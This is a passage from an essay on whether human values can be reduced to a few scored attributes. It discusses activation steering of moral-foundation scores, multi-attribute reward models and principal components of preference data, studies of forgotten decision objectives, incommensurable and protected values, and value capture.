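Some increase in authority and purity would be realistic. But authority rose more than loyalty did, and care and fairness fell, although they should have risen slightly according to the human data. All five scores ended up between 26.9 and 30.6, so the main effect was to bring them closer together. Subtracting the direction raised loyalty by 1.0 when it should have lowered it. It also reduced Gemma's distance from the Norwegian average from 5.42 to 1.87, so a small distance is little evidence that a model has the intended values.

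The method was crude, using one pair of sentences, one layer and one strength. Directions based on hundreds of scenarios may be cleaner, but their effects still extend beyond one questionnaire. In *Tracing Moral Foundations*, steering also shifted the models' answers about Schwartz's values and political ideology. Steering toward the foundations that conservatives favor moved the answers in a conservative direction.

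Plain instructions moved Gemma's scores further. When Andersen and Dichas told it to be someone who puts the individual first, and then someone who puts the community first, its scores for care and fairness and for the other three foundations shifted by an average of 16 points. The instructions changed groups of foundations together, so this result doesn't show that a developer could adjust loyalty alone.

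### Five scores for a good answer

A separate question is whether the human preferences that developers use in training reduce to a few components. Usually, people compare or rate a language model's responses, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Some reward models predict several scores instead of one. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known dataset for training them, though it is now mainly of historical interest. About 1,000 American annotators rated two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, giving each response five scores, each from 0 to 4. The table shows how well annotators agreed on each score (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and how closely each score followed the helpfulness score.

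| Attribute | Agreement between annotators | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The five scores contain fewer than five separate pieces of information. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so a single component accounts for 97% of their variation. Coherence correlated more strongly with helpfulness in an earlier version of the dataset (0.63), and Wang and colleagues think it matters less now because nearly all the responses are coherent.

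To train a language model, the researchers combined the scores with an additive rule:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

They chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on a benchmark. They did not claim that correctness deserves more weight than helpfulness.

None of the five attributes is a moral value, except perhaps correctness, which is related to honesty. The dataset was also poorly suited to studying differences in values. The researchers removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept only the three most similar ratings of each response, discarding about half of the ratings in all. They acknowledge that some disagreement reflects personal preference rather than error. This filtering makes the data more consistent but removes some of the disagreement that a study of people's values would try to explain.

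### Finding components in people's choices

Researchers can extract the attributes from the choices instead of choosing them in advance. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 550,000 pairs of responses in which a person or another model had picked the better one. They turned each response into a list of 2,048 or more numbers and subtracted the rejected response's list from the chosen one's.

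Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can serve as a small reward model. To adapt to a new kind of preference, the method gives more weight to the directions that predict a few example choices well, then adds up the weighted scores.

Accuracy stopped improving at about 100 components, far fewer than 2,048 but far more than the five or six attributes on most lists. The table compares the method with a single trained score and with 100 random directions weighted in the same way. RPR tests preferences for particular qualities, such as humor and scientific rigor, and RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. Where the researchers tried two kinds of random direction, the table shows the better one.

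| Source of the numbers | Test | Single score | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | RPR | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | RPR | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 2B | RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | RewardBench | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% |

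The principal components were always best, but for Gemma 2B on RPR, random directions provided 72% of their improvement over a single score. Most of that gain must therefore have come from adjusting the weights to a few examples, which the single score could not do, rather than from finding meaningful components. The "users" were also benchmark categories, whereas real people may want humor in one answer and rigor in the next.

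A single component can also match more than one attribute. In Gemma 2B, the same component was best at predicting preferences for humor and for user-friendliness. Luo and colleagues did not examine all the components by hand, and some may be hard to interpret because principal component analysis finds the main ways responses differ, which may not be the differences people care about.

Other researchers describe preferences in words. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices that people had made between two chatbot answers. GPT-4o gave 4,469 different reasons, which the researchers grouped into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that applied to at least 1% of the choices, and these covered more than 89% of the reasons.

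This figure is the share of GPT-4o's explanations that fit one of the 21 labels, although the paper describes it as the share of variation in preferences. It doesn't measure how many choices the labels would predict. Broad labels also make high coverage easy, and "clarity" alone includes 474 of the original reasons. In a separate check, 50 people tried to explain other people's choices, and they picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. That suggests GPT-4o's reasons are plausible, but they may not be the real reasons for the choices.

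The most common categories were clarity, thoroughness, accuracy, conciseness and relevance, and their importance depended on the topic. Humor hardly mattered in answers about computer science but mattered in answers about the arts, so a fixed weight for humor could not suit both.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to seven preference datasets and also found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the explanatory power. Another related study, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, covers six datasets and reports 5 to 10 features per dataset, such as a preference for answers with several paragraphs and headers.

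Such features describe how an answer is written more than what is morally right. Some reward models do include moral content. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one feature that responds to privacy, respect and responsible communication, and another that responds to calculations and programming. But if people mostly ask chatbots for facts, code and drafts, their choices will mostly show what they like in those kinds of answers. Even if a few attributes predict those choices well, that is weak evidence that a few could describe people's moral values.

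### Thousands of values under a few headings

Researchers who collect values from conversations get much longer lists. Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found thousands of values that a language model expresses in real use, and arranged them in a hierarchy under a few headings (*Values in the Wild*, 2025).

This doesn't contradict the short lists, because several names can describe one dimension. If "thoroughness", "completeness" and "attention to detail" nearly always appear in the same conversations, they are three names for almost the same thing. To find out how many dimensions the thousands of names represent, researchers would have to study which values appear together, as psychologists do with questionnaire answers.

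The headings aren't dimensions either. Honesty and tact could both belong under a heading about how to treat other people, but they conflict when someone asks for an opinion of a bad poem. A single score for that heading wouldn't show how the model chooses between them.

Short and long lists also treat rare values differently. Vodrahalli and colleagues dropped every category that applied to less than 1% of choices, which makes sense for predicting most choices. But if one comparison in 10,000 involves a request to find out where a former partner now lives, a reward model could get every such case wrong and lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

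## What do lists of attributes leave out?

A list of attributes can leave something out because nobody thought of it, and adding an attribute fixes that. But a list of any length leaves out things about how people compare values, why they make a choice, and what a value means to them.

### Objectives that people forget

Decision analysts often begin by asking people what matters to them. Bond and colleagues tested how complete the answers are. Business students wrote down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a school or a summer internship. They then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a master list of about 30 and matched those to the ones they had written down. The table shows the averages.

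| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Already in their notes | Recognized only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| School (executives) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Many of the forgotten objectives were important. The executives ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had named. Of these executives, 35% had not named the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. The students choosing an internship were making that decision at the time and had a week to think about it, but they still forgot objectives that they rated 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had named. They gave only 2.9 to mentoring other employees, an extra objective that nobody had mentioned, so they weren't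 just approving whatever they saw.

Experienced managers did no better. Keeney interviewed 12 leaders of a new software company owned by the disk-drive maker Seagate about what the company should achieve. Together they named 39 specific objectives, and they later agreed that the combined list represented the company's goals. On average, each leader had named 14 of them, or 36%.

The share depends on how finely the researchers divide the list. The internship list, for example, has separate entries for enhancing one's resume and for becoming more attractive to employers. Students could match one note to several entries, which reduces this problem. Bond and colleagues also didn't test whether forgetting objectives led to worse decisions, and none of the decisions they studied was mainly moral.

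Still, the results are a reason to doubt lists that researchers build from people's first answers. The 18 mentions of dependents in Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey show how many people thought of them, but far more might care about them if reminded.

### Can we just make the list longer?

Those who favor decomposition can reply that a forgotten attribute is easy to add. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested ways to help people find objectives they had missed. They asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship, and the students named 6.4 on average. The researchers then gave each student one of six requests to add more. All but the simplest included a message that people typically list less than half of their important objectives on the first attempt.

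| Request | Objectives added on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| Message, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Message, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Message, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Message, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Message, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 |

Students who only reviewed their lists added almost no objectives, probably because they thought the lists were complete. The message and an ambitious target each led students to add many more. The students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9), so they weren't padding their lists.

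Examples were less helpful. In another experiment, students who saw four sample objectives before writing their own later recognized 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no examples. The samples may have kept their attention on similar objectives. The kidney survey may have had the same problem, because its question gave age as an example.

A longer list isn't always better, because every attribute also has to be usable. Keeney and Gregory propose five criteria for a good attribute, which Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, explain one by one. We can apply them to the merit scores in the example of the two casualties:

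- **Unambiguous:** A score should have a clear meaning. A merit score of 0.5 fails if it could mean either that a casualty is partly to blame or that nobody knows who is to blame.
- **Comprehensive:** The scale should cover every outcome that could occur. A scale with only "attacker" and "victim" has no place for a victim who provoked the attack.
- **Direct:** The scale should describe the thing that matters. A criminal record is only an indirect sign of who started this fight.
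- **Operational:** People should be able to get the information and make trade-offs with it. A medic can rarely establish blame in a few minutes.
- **Understandable:** The people deciding should be able to understand the scores and explain them to others.

Need does better on most of these criteria, since a medic can check a pulse and look at a wound. Values that are easy to observe tend to score better. Franco and Montibeller note that analysts may remove an objective if they cannot obtain important information it requires. That may be sensible when choosing a factory site, but a hospice that removed dignity for this reason would leave out one of its main purposes.

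Analysts can often keep a concern from being left out of a decision by writing their own scale for it. Franco and Montibeller describe a scale for a factory's supply of skilled labor, which runs from skilled workers being widely available in the region to the factory having to train every new employee. A hospice could describe several levels of dignity, from patients who decide how they spend their day to patients who wait hours for help with washing. The scale would miss some of what dignity means, but the decision would still take dignity into account.

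Franco and Montibeller also say that the set of objectives as a whole should include everything essential, be as short as possible and count no concern twice. These aims conflict, and describing a concern in more detail tends to raise its weight, as in the experiments on splitting attributes. Adding to the list to fix an omission can therefore distort the balance among the other values.

### Values without a common scale

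Even a complete list may not be enough to rank the options. Philosophers call two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The small-improvement argument applies to this example as follows:

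1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the better-paid legal career would be better than the musical one.
5. Therefore, the two original careers are not equally good, and neither is better.

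If the argument is sound, no additive model can represent the person's values. An additive model gives each career a single total. If neither total is higher, the totals are equal, and any improvement to one career must put it ahead. Adding attributes doesn't help, because each career still gets one total. The problem doesn't arise in Debreu's theorem because the theorem applies only when the person can rank all the options.

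The same thing can happen in moral decisions. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. A slightly better chance of being useful to the army would probably not have settled the matter.

Some philosophers reply that one option is better and we don't know which. Others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, so for some men it is neither true nor false that they are bald. It may also be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. On this view, the argument's first step is wrong because it treats an unclear comparison as a definite "no".

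Ruth Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they seem too different to be exactly equal.

Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that one small change in a single respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If she is right, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up the series to Michelangelo.

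Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". A long series of small steps can cross a boundary even if no single step seems to. For example, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough of them leaves a single grain, which is not a heap.

### Models that leave some comparisons open

A model can represent Raz's example without settling this dispute if it doesn't have to rank every pair of options. Suppose we score the careers on security and artistic fulfillment. The legal career scores 0.9 and 0.3, and the musical one scores 0.3 and 0.9. Better pay raises the legal career's security score to 0.95. The person thinks any weight on security between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable, so we call one career better only if its total is higher at every weight in that range.

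| Weight on security | Law | Better-paid law | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

The better-paid legal career beats the original one throughout the range, but neither legal career beats music throughout, and music doesn't beat either of them throughout. Two attributes are enough to reproduce this pattern from Raz's example, but the model can no longer always identify a best option.

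People who explain the example by vagueness can use the same model, treating each weight as one way of making "better" precise. Chang thinks such incomplete rankings leave out the difference between options that are on a par and options that can't be compared at all. The difference matters because, in her view, only a choice between comparable options can be justified. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, she also argues that we can't represent parity by giving each option a range of values instead of a single number.

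An incomplete ranking also needs a rule for choosing when no option ranks best. One rule permits any option that isn't worse than some other available option. But suppose someone gives up the musical career for a legal career, and later gives that up for a musical career slightly worse than the first. The rule permits both switches, even though together they leave the person worse off.

The philosopher John Broome replies that someone who chooses law over music has also rejected every worse career in music. The person can still take one of those careers later, but only by disowning the earlier choice. This seems a reasonable standard for a person, but a model that scores only the currently available options can't apply it, because it has no record of the person's earlier choices.

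Raz gives another example, in which a person offers someone a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would be indignant at the offer. Raz thinks this is because refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of that kind of companionship, not because companionship is worth more. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. But if Raz is right, asking a couple how much money would make up for a month apart requires them to think about their marriage in a way that people in such a marriage refuse to, so their answer wouldn't measure a weight they already had.

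### Refusing to trade

In a 2000 study of refusals like this, Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who could either pay for a transplant to save a young boy or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of an administrator who chose the hospital's other needs, and also of one who saved the boy but took a long time to decide. When the administrator had to choose which of two boys to save, participants thought better of one who took a long time.

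Tetlock calls the first choice a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as money. He calls the second a tragic trade-off because both values are sacred. An attribute model that compared only outcomes would miss part of what people objected to. The boy lived whether the administrator decided quickly or slowly, but long deliberation suggested that the boy's life had a price.

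In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca defined a similar idea, the protected value, as one that people say they would not trade for anything, however large the benefit. People with protected values also tend to think that the amount of harm makes little difference, so that destroying a small part of a forest is as wrong as destroying a large part. They often care especially about their own part in the harm, and might refuse to cut down one forest even if doing so would stop someone else from cutting down two.

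Better attributes can fix some omissions. A model that scores only the area of forest lost will misrepresent someone who objects to taking part in any destruction, but adding an attribute for whether the person takes part would capture that objection.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who refuse to trade off a value keep refusing when questioned further. Baron and Leshner reported in 2000 that people often gave up an absolute refusal after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm was small and unlikely compared with the benefit. Tetlock similarly found that people often accept a taboo trade-off if someone redescribes it as a tragic or routine one. An administrator who turns down an expensive transplant "to save money" causes outrage, but might cause less by explaining that the money will save other patients.

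Other refusals grow stronger when money is offered. In a study published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about possible peace deals. Among those who regarded the disputed issues as sacred, adding money to a deal increased opposition to it. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values. A simple additive model in which money can only improve a deal cannot explain why adding it increased opposition. Researchers could include insult as another attribute, but they would have to know in advance which offers people would find insulting.

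The usual reply is that a model can treat a protected value as a veto, like the ethics committee's rule on consent, and add up scores only for the options that pass. This fits Tetlock's results fairly well, because the model never weighs the protected value against other values. It also allows for people whose refusals are sincere but apply only in some cases, since an analyst can ask which cases the veto covers.

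Vetoes give no guidance when every option violates one, as in a tragic trade-off. Risk is a harder problem. Nearly every operation has some chance of killing the patient, so a hospital that vetoed any risk of causing death could perform almost none. It could instead exclude only operations with a risk above 1 in 10,000, but choosing that limit means deciding how much risk a benefit can justify, which is the kind of trade-off the veto was meant to avoid. The limit can also give inconsistent answers. Two operations with a risk of 0.8 in 10,000 each would be allowed separately, but a single procedure combining them would be excluded because its risk would be about 1.6 in 10,000.

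### The same choice for different reasons

A model can also predict every choice a person makes but leave out the reasons. In an example from Immanuel Kant, a shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price. He might do this out of honesty, or because a reputation for honesty is good for business.

One person may be honest because they value honesty, and another because they want to protect their reputation. If the two would act differently in some situation, such as when cheating would never come to light, researchers can capture this difference by adding an attribute for reputation and test cases that separate it from honesty. But if the two would never act differently, researchers can't tell them apart from their choices, although most people think better of the one who values honesty.

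Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans whether such differences matter to them in AI systems. Participants had to assume that the three imaginary systems they compared were equally accurate. One couldn't explain its decisions. Another explained its decisions accurately, but its reasoning could feel foreign to human ways of thinking. The third also gave accurate explanations and reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would.

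When asked about 16 kinds of task, a statistically significant majority of people preferred human-like reasoning for five, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. They were least likely to have a preference about weather forecasts and scheduling meetings. For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, more than a quarter thought it essential that a system decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter thought it very desirable.

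The wording probably increased support for human-like reasoning, since few people would choose "foreign" over "thoughtful" and "informed". Participants also chose between descriptions without using any of the systems. But the descriptions were the same for every task, so the difference between tasks is still informative. People seem to care more about how a system reasons when its decision concerns someone's life or liberty.

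Supporters of decomposition can point out that an additive model meets part of this demand. Its explanation is the calculation it used, whereas the reasoning a language model writes out often differs from the process that produced its answer. Keswani and colleagues accept that simple models are easier to check, but note that these models may still combine the attributes in a way that people don't.

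*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separated shared decisions from shared reasons, with 121 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants completed a questionnaire about Schwartz's values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors, and chose which advisor they would want to ask. In one dilemma, someone must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. The table shows the replies to this dilemma for a person who values benevolence over achievement, and how often participants chose each kind of advisor across all eight dilemmas.

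| What the advisor shares with the person | Advice | Reason given | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home | You can care for a friend without overextending yourself | 40% |

The most popular advisor used the person's own values to argue for the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted an alternative that still respected what they cared about. The result is weaker evidence that shared reasons matter than it appears, because participants chose the first two advisors about equally often, and those two differed only in the reasons they gave for the same decision.

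Another possible explanation is that some people chose the "reasons only" advisor because they agreed with its decision too. The researchers inferred participants' preferred decisions from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do in these dilemmas, and general values are a poor guide to particular choices.

Preferences changed when participants considered giving the advisors new tasks. The advisor that shared both gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that shared only their reasons, though no advisor was clearly the favorite. Participants often turned down every advisor, including the one that shared both. They declined help in 12% of cases when they would only consult the advisor, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. The figures for consulting and acting are comparable because they cover the same six tasks, but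 the drafting tasks were different.

### What a value means

Scores also leave out most of what a value means to the person who holds it. Two people could both score 0.8 on loyalty even if one thinks it means never criticizing a friend in public and the other thinks it means telling a friend the truth when nobody else will. The score doesn't show what either of them would count as a betrayal.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) that preferences can't capture the full meaning of concepts like loyalty or cruelty, which both describe an act and judge it. People form preferences by considering their values in a particular situation, and may form different ones when they understand the situation better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role, such as assistant, and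 that the people affected should agree on those standards.

This changes the problem but doesn't fully remove it, because a good assistant should be both honest and kind, and someone still has to decide what it should do when the two conflict. But people can argue about a standard and give reasons for changing it, which is difficult with a weight that researchers have inferred from choices.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to record values in more detail. They define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing well. A language model interviews each participant about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult question, then writes a short card describing what the participant thinks the chatbot should attend to. If the question comes from someone seeking advice about an abortion, the card might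 mention that person's doubts and the people they trust, instead of just "autonomy".

Participants then compare cards by reading about someone who moved from one value to another in a particular situation and judging whether that person became wiser. The researchers combine these judgments into what they call a moral graph, which links each value to those that people consider wiser in the same situation. No one has to assign weights, and a value can be best in one situation but not in another. The graph can also represent a change of values as an improvement, whereas a model that only tracks changing answers doesn't show whether people learned something or got tired.

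In a trial with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including one on abortion, 89.1% felt the process represented them well. 89% thought the resulting graph was fair, even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. But people can be satisfied with a process that describes them inaccurately, and a language model that writes the cards describing everyone's values may make those values sound more reasonable and more alike than they are. The trial also didn't test how well the cards predict people's choices, so it doesn't show whether they predict better than a few scores would.

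More attributes could capture part of this detail. Researchers could divide loyalty into discretion and frankness, for example, but they would have to divide it again whenever a new case revealed another difference in meaning. A written description can guide people in cases its author never considered, though they have to interpret it and may disagree about what it implies.

### When a score replaces the value

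The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes what happens to people after someone turns their values into scores, a process he calls value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually as a number, and the simplified version takes over their decisions. For example, someone might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up pursuing steps at the expense of their knees.

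One of Nguyen's main examples is the ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Applicants once had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, since schools had different strengths. After a single ranking appeared, many tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them. They no longer had to decide what mattered to them, because whoever designed the ranking had already decided for them.

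Nguyen accepts that large institutions need metrics that mean the same thing to people who have never met, which requires leaving out local detail. He objects to letting such a metric define a person's own goals. A hospital might reasonably score nurses' care to find out which wards need more staff. But if the nurses start to think good care is whatever raises the score, they may stop sitting with dying patients, which the score doesn't record.

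A hospital that scores nurses on a list of attributes could add one for time spent with dying patients, but nurses could then aim for a high score on that too. It would help more to let nurses question and rewrite the list, and to keep the scores out of decisions about pay. Decision analysis at its best already works this way, since people build a list for one of their own decisions and can change it when the result seems wrong.

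Value capture also complicates the evidence that a few attributes can predict what people choose. If nurses start to care only about what the hospital scores, a model based on those scores will predict their decisions better because their values have become simpler. The model will describe their original values no better than it did before.
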